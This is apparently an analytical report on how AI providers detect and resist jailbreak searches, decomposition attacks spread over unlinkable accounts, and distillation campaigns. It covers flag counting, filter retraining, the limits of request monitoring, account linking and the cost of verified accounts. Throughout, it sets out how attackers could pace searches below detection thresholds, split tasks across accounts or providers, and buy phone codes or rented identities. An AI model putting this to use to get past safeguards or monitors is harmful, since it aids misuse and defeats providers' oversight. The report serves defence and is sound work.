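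A still milder response is to delay the answer. OpenAI runs extra automated checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6, which can slow the answer. If an account has sent many suspicious requests recently, the checks may run on everything it sends to certain models, so a security researcher could wait longer even for help with a letter. These account-wide checks are temporary, but new flags can extend them, and reporting a mistake does not end them immediately. Users can retry with a faster, less capable model.

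A delay does little to stop someone with many accounts. Suppose an attack triggers 250,000 flags and each flag delays the response by 30 seconds. One account sending its queries in sequence would be delayed by 87 days, but 1,000 accounts working at once would be delayed by only about two hours. The delay matters more if the attacker must see each answer before choosing the next query.

Anthropic also charges for some refusals, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies when its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers block a request before any output. Anthropic says these are the categories with the fewest false positives as of September 2026, but honest customers still pay when their requests are wrongly refused. Attackers can't avoid the charge by opening new accounts, but it is small. AISI's 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier cost about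 $330, and at that average price 250,000 refusals would cost about $125.

Holding an exchange for human review gives the attacker no quick feedback, but an attacker can easily overwhelm the reviewers. At five minutes per flag, an attack that added 250,000 flags in a day would require more than 2,600 reviewers, and honest customers in the queue would have to wait while those flags were reviewed. Holding exchanges therefore makes sense only for a small number of very serious cases.

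### Counting flags across all accounts

A search for a jailbreak produces many flags before it succeeds. Suppose an attacker sends 500,000 queries and the filter flags half of them, which leaves 250,000 flags. A service that handles 10 million exchanges a day at a flag rate of 0.05%, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic, expects

10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000 flags a day

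If the attacker finishes in one day, that day's total rises to 255,000 flags, 51 times the usual number. Spreading the search over 25,000 accounts leaves only ten flags on each but does not change the total.

The attacker can instead slow down. To add no more than 10% to the daily background, the search can produce only 500 flags a day, so it takes

250,000 / (0.10 × 5,000) = 500 days

This allows 1,000 queries a day for more than 16 months. If the provider retrained its filter weekly, it would change about 71 times during the search, so what the attacker learned in the first months might no longer apply.

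Even a 10% rise may be detectable if it lasts. Suppose the daily total normally varies by about 500 either way. A single day with 500 extra flags would look ordinary, but the average over 30 independent days varies by only 500/√30, or about 91, so a sustained increase of 500 flags a day would stand out. The provider should track the flag rate as well as the count, since the count also rises when the service gains customers.

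It is also much more useful for the provider to count final flags than exchanges that a first classifier sends to a second. In Anthropic's cascade of two classifiers, the first sent about 10% of traffic to the second, which would be 1 million exchanges a day here. A search could stay within 10% of that figure and finish in five days, even if all its queries went to the second classifier. Separating final flags by subject helps further. If biology accounted for 500 of the 5,000 daily flags, a search confined to biology would need 5,000 days to stay within 10% of the biology count.

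These figures depend on the assumptions. If only a tenth of the attacker's queries were flagged, the attacker would need 100 days instead of 500. A service ten times larger has ten times the background, which would cut the 500 days to 50.

A surge in the total shows that something is happening but doesn't identify the queries responsible. This hardly matters in the one-day attack, because about 98% of that day's flags come from the attacker. In the slow version the share is only 9%, so the provider would need to group related queries across accounts to find the attacker's queries. A news event or a customer's faulty program can also cause a surge, so someone should look at a sample of the flagged exchanges before the provider tightens its rules.

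The exemption from bans in AISI's test was important because, as Davies and colleagues note, repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban. If each account could collect ten flags before being banned, the hypothetical search would need 25,000 accounts, costing $50,000 at $2 each or $1,250 at 5 cents each. Bans are therefore a much bigger obstacle to finding a jailbreak than to using one. But the attacker pays for the search only once, and anyone can then use a universal jailbreak from a new account.

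### Retraining the filter on a few attacks

The provider can respond to a successful jailbreak by retraining its filter. It collects a few examples of the attack and has a language model write many variants that use the same technique to ask for other forbidden things. It then retrains the filter on these variants together with harmless queries. Unlike a ban, the new filter applies to every account, including those the attacker has not opened yet.

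In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six jailbreak techniques against three language models, each behind a small input filter. They gave the defence one successful example of each technique and generated 1,000 variants from it. Retraining the filter on these variants cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for the same techniques and more than 15-fold for altered versions it had not seen.

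Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% when Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% when they used the full set of generated variants. They also had a language model write text-matching rules, which worked well on the original techniques but much less well on altered ones.

The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless queries, but this test was probably too easy. The harmless queries came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from which the compilers had removed inappropriate content. They may also have removed many of the legitimate but sensitive questions that a retrained filter is most likely to refuse. Peng and colleagues also used harmless queries from the same collection to retrain the filter, which they say may partly explain the result. The attackers in their test did not adapt to the retrained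 filter.

A later study, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), tested how well a filter keeps up over time, using ten months of real requests that included both harmless queries and jailbreak attempts. The researchers trained a detector on human-labelled examples, then retrained it every week on its own judgments of new requests, so no one had to label the new data. The share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

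A detector that learns from its own judgments can also reinforce its mistakes. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, jailbreaks changed slowly enough that this did not happen. An attacker with thousands of accounts might change the traffic much faster, perhaps on purpose, so a provider would be wise to have people check some of the detector's labels.

### Patches in 2026, and when they come too late

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 gives some idea of how long a patch takes. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. By 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over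 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many.

The 99% figure applies to one specific technique, and the results of Peng and colleagues suggest that altered versions would get through more often. The suspension also kept attackers from using the technique on Fable 5 while Anthropic prepared the patch, a protection that providers don't have if they keep their service running.

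Anthropic says the technique revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't already do. It now proposes to respond more urgently to more severe jailbreaks. Its draft severity scale is based on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easily an attacker can find and use it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

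Retraining can also remove false blocks, but this may take just as long. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so people asking about their lab results, among others, got a weaker model. The company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and generating new training data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing.

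Frequent patching seems to make attacks harder. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although every model he discussed remained breakable. After each patch, an attacker may have to search again, and a new automated search produces another large batch of flags. UK AISI warns in its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* post that its search method is general and a single patch won't stop it, but adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have developed defences against it.

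The provider needs a constant supply of new attacks to learn from. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, lists the developers' own red teams, bug bounties and government testers as sources. All of these depend on someone finding the attack and reporting it. A person who finds a jailbreak, keeps it private and uses it rarely may give the provider nothing to train on.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could recognise a successful attack afterwards, even if it couldn't stop the answer in time. They warn that patching alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. Patching works better when the attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the provider can interrupt the attack before it finishes.

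## What request records cannot show when accounts cannot be linked

Monitors that group requests across accounts work when the pieces of an attack resemble one another more than they resemble other customers' requests. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that without this resemblance, a provider, however well it understands each request, can stop decomposition attacks only by refusing honest customers who ask for the same things.

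### Two worlds with identical records

Suppose three accounts each send one request, the first for A, the second for B and the third for C. Honest customers also ask for each of these, but anyone who has all three answers can complete a forbidden task. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers on their own computer, or three strangers might each want one answer and never combine them. In both cases, the provider receives the same words from the same accounts in the same order.

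Any rule the provider applies to its records will therefore lead to the same decisions in both worlds. If the provider releases all three answers, the attack succeeds in the first world. If it withholds one, it stops the attack in the first world but wrongly refuses an honest customer in the second. The provider can't tell from its records which world it is in, a result that Sun and colleagues call non-identification.

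Further analysis of the same records can't distinguish the two worlds, because embeddings, classifier scores, summaries, the model's activations and its draft answers all come from the requests, which are the same in both. Reading the answer together with the query, which improved Anthropic's filters, can reveal that a request is worse than it looks, but not who will hold the answer afterwards.

Sun and colleagues imagined an ideal defender to find the best result any such defence could achieve. This defender has the complete history and unlimited computing power, and it knows exactly which piece of which task each request provides and which accounts are linkable. It doesn't know what requests will arrive later or who combines the answers. No weaker defence can beat it, because it could ignore its extra knowledge and copy that defence.

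### The price of stopping one attempt

The first result covers an attacker who asks for each piece once and doesn't try again after a refusal. A matched benign request is an honest customer's request for a piece that an attack also needs. The crucial assumption is that the attacker's request looks no different from the matched benign ones, so that each is equally likely to be the attacker's. The lowest attack success rate that the ideal defender can guarantee for every task is then

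max(0, 1 − B/D)

*B* is the average number of matched benign requests that the defender blocks during one attack. Each protected task has a piece that the fewest honest customers ask for. *D* is the number of requests they make for that piece, added up over all the tasks.

Suppose there is one task with three pieces, and ten honest customers ask for each piece, so *D* is 10. If the defender blocks five honest requests on average, the attack success rate is 1 − 5/10, or 50%. To stop the attack every time, the defender would have to block ten honest requests.

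The defender can achieve this by tossing a coin before the attack begins and blocking requests for piece A only if it lands heads. In that case it blocks all 11 requests, ten from honest users and one from the attacker. This stops half of all attacks and blocks five honest requests on average.

No rule can do better. The attacker's request for A is equally likely to be any of the 11, so a defender that blocks it with probability *p* must also block an average of 10*p* honest requests for A. The same applies to B and C. To stop the attack with probability *r*, the defender must block at least one of the attacker's three requests with that probability, so the three blocking probabilities must add up to at least *r*. The defender therefore blocks an average of at least 10*r* honest requests, which means that blocking an average of five can stop at most half the attacks.

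Spreading the refusals over all three pieces is worse, because some of them are wasted on attacks the defender has already stopped by blocking another piece. If the defender blocks every request with probability 1/6, it still blocks five of the 30 honest requests on average, but the attack succeeds (5/6)³ ≈ 58% of the time.

If there are several tasks, the defender should use the same coin toss for all of them. If two tasks had separate coin tosses, an attacker satisfied with completing either one would succeed 75% of the time.

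The number of honest customers the defender must refuse depends on the rarest piece of the task. If a task needs ten common pieces and one that only two honest customers ask for, *D* is 2, and the defender can stop the attack completely by refusing those two customers. The limit matters most for tasks that an attacker can build entirely from pieces that many honest customers ask for.

### Regular customers and newcomers

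The calculation changes if the defender can recognise honest customers. Suppose all the honest requests for a piece come from one long-standing customer, while the attacker uses a new account for every request. If the defender refuses each account's first request for that piece, the regular customer is inconvenienced only once and the attacker never gets the piece.

Sun and colleagues calculated both extremes for 91 tasks with 11,393 matched benign requests. When honest users were recognisable as regulars, full protection required refusing 0.80% of those requests, or one per task. When everyone looked new, it required refusing 17.54%. This follows from the formula, since *D* was 1,998 and 1,998/11,393 = 17.54%. In that case, a provider willing to refuse only 1% of matched benign requests could not lower the attack success rate below 94%.

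The researchers also tried 800 random ways of assigning the benign requests to recognisable groups. When the rule against newcomers refused 1% of matched benign requests, the median attack success rate was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%.

Nobody outside the providers knows where real traffic falls in this range. A business product with yearly contracts probably has many regulars, while a free chat service with constant new sign-ups has fewer. The favourable case also requires the attacker to look like a newcomer, and someone using stolen accounts might not.

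### When the attacker can try again

If the attacker can make *R* attempts at each piece, the defender has to refuse all *R* to keep the piece from them. It must then also refuse honest customers each time they repeat the same request. The lowest attack success rate becomes

max(0, 1 − b/(d(R − (R − 1)b)))

The false-block rate *b* is the share of matched benign requests, including repeats, that the defender refuses. The constant *d* is the share the defender would have to refuse for full protection if everyone tried only once.

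The formula follows from counting requests. Suppose the defender switches on full protection with probability *x*. A share *d* of honest customers want a blocked piece, and when protection is on, each of them sends *R* requests and receives *R* refusals. Everyone else sends one request and gets an answer. For each honest customer, the provider then refuses an average of Rdx requests out of 1 + (R − 1)dx, so

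b = Rdx / (1 + (R − 1)dx)

Solving for *x* and subtracting it from 1 gives the attack success rate. The table shows the formula's results at a false-block rate of 1% of matched benign requests.

| Honest customers | d | Success with one attempt | Two attempts | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recognisable regular for each piece | 0.0080 | 0% | 37% | 92% |
| Median of the random groupings | 0.0506 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
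| Everyone looks new | 0.1754 | 94% | 97% | 99.6% |

Retries hurt the provider most in the first row, where it could stop every attack made in a single attempt. How much they hurt depends partly on how the provider counts false blocks. If it counts customers who never get their answer, and *f* is their share, the formula becomes max(0, 1 − f/d), which does not depend on the number of attempts. With *d* = 0.0506, denying 1% of customers an answer keeps attack success at 80% even after 16 attempts, although each denied customer receives 16 refusals. The 1% limit on refused requests is much stricter, because at 16 attempts it allows the provider to deny only 0.063% of customers an answer.

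This second way of counting seems fairer to the defender, because a customer who gives up after two refusals never receives the other 14. It still assumes an ideal defender that can recognise the same request in any wording, which real filters cannot do.

An attacker also learns more from a refusal than the provider does. The provider doesn't find out whether it refused an attacker or an honest customer, so it can't use its past decisions to improve the rule.

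### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To test practical defences, Sun and colleagues created 500 artificial cybersecurity programming tasks and ran them only in an isolated test environment. They used nine for development. Of the other 491, 262 met all their conditions: two commercial models refused the full task, the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone, and the answers to separate harmless-looking requests for pieces of the task combined into a program that passed automated tests. They then kept the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten matched benign requests. These tasks had 365 pieces, about four each.

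The matched benign requests were also artificial. Language models rewrote each attack piece for a harmless setting, and the researchers kept a rewritten request only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the original. They rotated which matching request counted as the attacker's, without changing anything the defence could see.

They set two limits on false blocks, 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of ordinary requests unrelated to the tasks. The ten policies included no defence at all and one with perfect knowledge of which piece each request provided. Sun and colleagues set the thresholds on separate tasks, then tested the policies on 21 of the 91 tasks and on 23 additional tasks of kinds that no defence had seen. These are the results when the attacker tried once:

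| Policy | Attack success, 21 tasks | Matched benign requests refused | Attack success, 23 new tasks | Matched benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in each request | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety filter | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
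| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of known tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| List of capabilities obtained | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of pieces, one record for everyone | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy reliably stopped attacks while staying within the false-block limits. The policies with low attack success rates achieved them by refusing many honest users. Badly chosen thresholds explain only part of this. Even with thresholds chosen directly on the new tasks, the best practical policy let 96.3% of attacks succeed when it could refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests, and 60.3% when it could refuse up to 10%.

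When the policy with perfect knowledge kept one record for all customers, it blocked the last missing piece of every task. Honest customers had often requested the other pieces between them, so the policy also refused honest requests for the last one. It had to decide as requests arrived, without knowing which piece it could block with the fewest wrong refusals, and its wrong-refusal rate was 22.4%. Choosing the pieces with hindsight would have lowered that rate to 17.1% on the same requests. When the policy kept a separate record for each group of linkable accounts, it wrongly refused nobody, but an attacker who used a new account for each piece always succeeded.

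The other policies also did poorly at distinguishing attackers from benign users, even when they detected requests for the pieces. Five of eight scoring methods separated those requests from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. But across 1,381 threshold settings on the new tasks, the median policy blocked attack requests only 1.03 times as often as matched benign requests.

Two simple policies did well on the first attempt in a separate test meant to check that the benchmark could detect a working defence. Within the limit on matched benign requests, the word-pattern policy let through 9% of attacks, and the policy that matched requests to known pieces let through none. After a single retry, both let through about 99%. Attackers who adjusted their behaviour after refusals succeeded far more often than those who did not.

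### Artificial tasks and artificial customers

The experiment can't show that real attack pieces look like ordinary requests, because the researchers made the benign requests by rewriting the attack pieces. They then varied which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so a policy based only on wording was bound to block both kinds about equally often. Real customers who need the same function might describe it differently, give more detail about their project or ask at a different stage of their work.

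A flaw in the construction shows how much such differences could matter. Every matched benign request began with the same 162 characters, which the original attack pieces lacked, so the word-pattern policy could separate the two sources almost perfectly. After the researchers deleted the shared text, no scoring method did much better than guessing. Rotating the attacker's role among the requests kept the flaw from revealing the attacker, but a real attacker who left a similar trace would be easy to catch.

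The flaw also weakens the test of the four policies that used a language model as a judge. These judges read only the first 400 characters of each request. In 2,488 of the 2,491 matched benign requests in the main test, those characters contained only background text, so the judge never read the question. The judges were also small models, with 2 billion parameters. Their poor results are little evidence of how well a larger model could do if it read whole requests, although the perfect-knowledge policy shows that better reading alone would not be enough under these conditions.

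The mathematics doesn't depend on any of these choices, but a provider has to judge how closely its own traffic fits the assumptions. The tests cover only one narrow field and use tasks that the researchers listed in advance.

A provider also has to decide how many false blocks it can accept. In one of the researchers' replays, matched benign requests made up 0.061% of honest traffic. Refusing 25.5% of them, as the perfect-knowledge policy did on the new tasks, would affect 0.0155% of all honest requests. That is lower than the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's filter flagged on real traffic, so a provider might find the trade-off worthwhile.

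Sun and colleagues warn that counting this way can understate how much a defence harms honest users. The refusals all fall on people doing a particular kind of work, and a quarter of their requests would fail. The 0.0155% figure also holds only if recognition is perfect and the list of forbidden tasks is short. A longer list would bring more ordinary requests under suspicion. Still, the theorem doesn't rule out accepting this trade-off. Refusing a quarter of the honest requests for one piece of a task might be justified if the task could kill many people.

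### Why monitors have still caught distributed attacks

This limit is consistent with the clustering monitor's success against attacks spread over many accounts, because the two tests used different honest traffic. Brown and colleagues did not require any honest user to ask for the same pieces as an attacker. Their monitor relies on features that the pieces of an attack have in common because they serve the same goal. In their published examples, several agents each used a different tool to look for the same hidden text in the same file, which unrelated users would rarely do.

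Brown and colleagues say that monitoring helps when the fragments leave enough repeated, related evidence, but does not solve distributed misuse. The monitor's advantage shrank as they added more harmless traffic. The theorem gives reason to expect this if some of the added conversations resembled attack pieces, though the test didn't establish that as the cause.

The TwinGate results have a similar explanation. In that earlier study, Sun and colleagues took harmless requests from general collections of instructions and chats. They also split about 250,000 harmless tasks with the same language models they used to split the harmful ones, so TwinGate couldn't succeed just by recognising the style of a split task. But the harmless tasks had different goals, and their pieces didn't need to match those of an attack. TwinGate succeeded against more than 76% of attacks, which shows that many attack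 pieces differ from general traffic in ways a model can learn.

In the later experiment, Sun and colleagues found no TwinGate setting that met both limits and blocked any attack pieces. Settings that met only the limit on matched benign requests refused 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic. This is weak evidence against the method itself, because Sun and colleagues used the public version without retraining it for long programming requests. That version initially processed only the first 64 tokens of each request. Extending this to 512 improved detection of the pieces but still produced no usable setting.

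The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. A monitor can catch an attack when its pieces share traces that honest requests lack, and the theorem applies when they don't. Neither kind of experiment measures how many real attacks fall into each group. The proportions probably vary by subject, since ordinary programmers ask for most components of a hacking tool, while few people ask for the rarer steps in making a weapon.

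### A similar limit for distillation

Distillation has no short list of necessary pieces, so the formulas above don't apply directly. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, examined the same problem for these campaigns. Honest accounts also act alike at times, for example when students face the same homework deadline or a company runs test scripts from several accounts. If a group of honest accounts that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share *π* of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share *α* of weeks, then

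detection rate ≤ α/π

Suppose such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider allows false alarms in 1% of weeks. The provider can then detect the campaign in at most 0.01/0.20 = 5% of weeks.

Khilar tested monitors on 17 weeks of real chat traffic that he had not used to design them. In each test, 50 attacking accounts replaced 50 honest ones. When the attacking accounts sent maths questions from a training collection, three monitors designed to detect coordinated groups caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier weeks, monitors that scored each account separately caught almost none. The group monitors never caught campaigns that used randomly chosen questions from real users.

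These monitors detected when accounts sent requests on the same subject, which doesn't prove copying. When ten honest accounts tested the model on a standard set of maths problems, the monitors raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks.

The encouraging detection rates also come from an easy setting, in which the 50 attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts observed. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, he found no monitor that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near 1%. Among 100,000 customers, 50 accounts would be 0.05%.

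A student model learned at most 42% as much from campaigns that escaped every monitor as from the easily detected one. This result comes from one student with 360 million parameters and one maths test, and an attacker with real customers may not face the same loss. Khilar considers relays of real customers' requests, like the one Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, the hardest case to detect, and possibly undetectable by any monitor that sees only queries. He did not simulate such a relay.

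At the other extreme, according to Khilar, Anthropic linked the accounts in its largest reported campaign because they all used one fixed prompt.

### Attacks that the theorem does not cover

The theorem applies only when each piece of the attack is something honest customers also request and the provider would normally allow. It doesn't cover a jailbreak that asks for forbidden material in one exchange, since a filter can judge that exchange alone. It also doesn't cover a search for an adversarial example, because the search sends many near-copies of one picture. Distillation campaigns with the repeated prompt patterns that Anthropic described also leave evidence that the theorem assumes is absent.

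Even for decomposition attacks, the limit is weaker if one piece is rare or if several tasks need the same piece, since refusing a shared piece can protect more than one task. When Sun and colleagues made 80% of the pieces shared between tasks, the share of matched benign requests that had to be refused for full protection fell from 17.54% to 13.41%.

The provider can also get around the limit with evidence from outside the request records. Reliable links between accounts, such as from identity checks, would help it tell one person from three strangers. If customers run programs on the provider's own machines, it may see them combine the pieces there. It could also restrict those programs so that having every piece is no longer enough to cause harm.

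Another possibility, proposed by Khilar, is to throttle a suspicious group of accounts at random times and check whether other accounts take over its work. Strangers have no reason to do each other's work, so a takeover suggests that one person controls the accounts. In simulations, this test caught every campaign that moved its work in response. It also flagged 82% to 98% of honest teams that switched to backup accounts when their usual ones slowed down. The test took 12 weeks, which is too long to stop an attacker who needs only eight answers.

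## Linking accounts and raising the price of new ones

Many of the defences above fail because the provider can't tell one person with eight accounts from eight different people, or because accounts are so easy to open. Providers can look for evidence that accounts belong to the same person, and they can require something at sign-up that is hard to get twice.

### Adding up weak signals

Accounts with the same owner may share a payment card, browser and device settings, a range of network addresses, query times, or prompt structure. Mismatches within a single account can also be a warning sign. Trend Micro, a security company, recommends checking whether the phone number's country fits the user's profile and login address.

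One signal is rarely enough. A standard way to combine several is to ask how much more often each one appears in pairs of accounts with the same owner than in unrelated pairs. This likelihood ratio (LR) multiplies the odds:

odds of one owner = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Suppose one attacker holds 1,000 of a service's one million accounts. The starting odds that two accounts picked at random both belong to the attacker are about one in a million. The rates below are invented.

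| Signal | Pairs with one owner | Unrelated pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network range | 30% | 0.01% | 3,000 |
| Synchronised timing | 50% | 0.5% | 100 |
| Same prompt template | 60% | 0.06% | 1,000 |

Accounts that share only a network range have a 0.3% chance of having the same owner. Synchronised timing raises that chance to 23%, and a shared template raises it to 99.7%.

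Links like these make bans more expensive for the attacker. In the earlier example of a million-query attack, each account cost $2 and lasted 1,000 queries, and the total bill was $12,000. If the provider can use one detected account to find and close the whole group after an average of 100 queries per account, the attacker needs 10,000 accounts and the total bill rises to $30,000.

### Offices, universities and resellers

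The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent among unrelated accounts, and often they aren't. Students in one class, for example, share a network, a deadline and an assignment that they paste into their prompts. Suppose that, for such reasons, just 1% of unrelated pairs on the same network also share timing and a template. The three signals then have a combined likelihood ratio of 90,000 instead of 300 million, and the chance that the two accounts have one owner falls from 99.7% to about 8%.

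Grouping accounts makes such errors spread. If the provider links account A to B and B to C, a simple program puts all three in one group, so a single false link can merge an attacker's accounts with a university's. Legitimate resellers are even harder to group correctly, because all their customers may share the same servers and payment details. Banning everyone behind one of the proxy networks that Anthropic described would also cut off unrelated customers, some of whom may not know about the distillation.

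Linking accounts by network and device also produces errors that affect some users more than others. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) says that people using a VPN, which hides their network address, are more likely to be blocked, and that a browser's reading mode can interfere with the fingerprint a website takes of it. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, expects AI agents to make this worse because many unrelated users' agents will run on the same software from a small range of addresses.

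A provider can reduce the damage by giving little weight to any signal that thousands of accounts share. It can also set a joint limit for accounts that are probably linked, or monitor them together, and leave bans to a human reviewer. But it can't simply exempt universities. Anthropic named educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations as the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has tightened verification for all three.

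### What a phone number costs

Many websites send a code by text message to check that a new user has a phone number. Sellers with banks of SIM cards receive these codes for people opening fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the sellers' prices daily. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper based on the index, reports that it covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

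The table's prices are averages for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The totals multiply these prices by 65, the most accounts that the SEAT detector forced a model thief to open, and by 24,000, the number of accounts in Anthropic's February report.

| Code | Price | 65 accounts | 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
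| Meta, Grindr or Shopify, worldwide | $0.08 | $5 | $1,920 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 | $6.50 | $2,400 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 | $17 | $6,240 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 | $66 | $24,480 |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 | $211 | $77,760 |
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | $320 | $118,320 |

At the American price, a hobbyist could afford 65 accounts, and the 24,000 codes would add 0.04 cents to each of the 16 million exchanges. The Japanese price might deter a hobbyist, but $118,320 for all the codes would be a small expense for a company training its own large model. The company could also buy codes from a cheaper country unless the provider treated foreign numbers differently.

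Real costs may be higher. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time, compared with over 90% from another. If buyers also pay for failures, a 21% success rate raises the price per verified American account to $1.24, or about $29,700 for 24,000 accounts. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the type of SIM. Virtual numbers often carry data identifying them as business lines, which many platforms now block, whereas a physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's.

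Trend Micro's *SMS PVA* concludes that blocking known bad numbers doesn't work because the sellers have too many. One SIM card can also serve hundreds of platforms, which spreads its cost so that it deters little abuse on any one of them. Numbers from Japan and Australia are expensive because of SIM costs and photo ID rules, which suggests that telephone regulation affects the price more than anything an API provider does.

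### Cards, documents, deposits and time

These prices cover only the text message. An API account may also need a payment card or an identity document, and the index doesn't track accounts that have passed a document check. The $2 in the earlier examples is high for an American phone number, but probably far too low for an account verified with a real person's passport.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that card checks are weak because virtual cards can satisfy them. They also doubt remote document checks, because AI can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence and fraudsters can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

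A refundable deposit makes new accounts more expensive without requiring customers to give their names. If the provider holds $100 per account and money earns 5% a year, an honest customer loses $5 a year in interest. An attacker needs $6,500 for 65 accounts or $2.4 million for 24,000, and forfeits $100 with every ban. That would stop most hobbyists and might make a company reconsider. But an undetected attacker gets the money back, a stolen card can be used to pay the deposit, and some honest people don't have $100 to spare. A wrongful ban also does more harm because the customer loses the deposit, and the provider profits from it.

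Waiting periods and low starting limits mainly hinder attackers who need results quickly. If new accounts may send only ten queries a day for 30 days, a million-query attack within that month needs 3,334 accounts. A patient attacker can open accounts in advance and wait. If they open 100 a day, then after the first month another 100 will pass the waiting period every day. Limits that rise with paid use are harder to get around, since each ban also wastes the money the attacker spent building the account's history. None of these measures affects a decomposition attack that sends one query from each of eight accounts.

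### Identity checks and vetted users

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that verification unlocked advanced models and required a government ID, which could verify only one organisation at a time. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person verifying their identity must now present a physical document and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Business checks may compare the applicant's details with company registers and tax records. People who fail keep their existing access.

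Anthropic is introducing similar checks for "a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Persona, an outside company, collects the ID and a live selfie, usually in under five minutes.

Both companies require more from people who want help with advanced security work. Applicants to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program describe that work and attest to their own security controls. Anthropic offers individuals only its "Defense" tier.

 

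Anthropic also asks for details of the organisation and the person applying, and it requires most of those enrolled to let it keep their exchanges so that it can monitor them for misuse. Customers who use Claude through certain cloud platforms must link those accounts before they apply, so the programme gives Anthropic some of the linkage that ordinary accounts lack.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a lower tier, Blue, and a higher tier, Red. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. A specialised model available only in Red completed 95.0%, so a stolen Red account would be especially valuable.

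GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and in September 2026 the company reserved the model's strongest security features for a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). That level is for models that can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Its later Daybreak rules allow Astra's reduced refusals only within organisations approved for Red, which individuals can't apply for.

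### Rented people, stolen keys and other providers

An identity check shows who opened an account, which may not be who uses it. If a service doesn't limit how many accounts each person can verify, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass checks and then hand over the accounts. With a limit of one, an attacker who pays people a hypothetical $20 each would spend $1,300 on 65 accounts and $480,000 on 24,000. A large company might still be able to afford the larger sum, but it would find it difficult to recruit 24,000 people unnoticed. The attacker would also have to recruit another person after each ban, whereas a SIM seller can easily replace a banned phone number.

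A proxy service can avoid most of this recruitment by reselling access through a few verified business accounts with high limits. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling or proxying their access, but it still has to detect those who do. High query volume might reveal a large reseller, though a verified company with a busy product can have similar volume.

Attackers can also steal access from honest customers. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to protect their accounts with hardware security keys. Hardware keys protect the login, but an attacker who copies an API key from a customer's program doesn't need to log in. For GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, OpenAI therefore also restricts API requests to an approved list of network addresses.

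Even perfect checks at one company don't stop an attacker from splitting a task across several. Someone could send four pieces of an eight-piece task to OpenAI and four to Anthropic under their real name, and neither company would have the whole set. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Indicators such as network addresses or a repeated prompt template can help others recognise a large campaign, but with eight ordinary questions there may be nothing to share except the questions.

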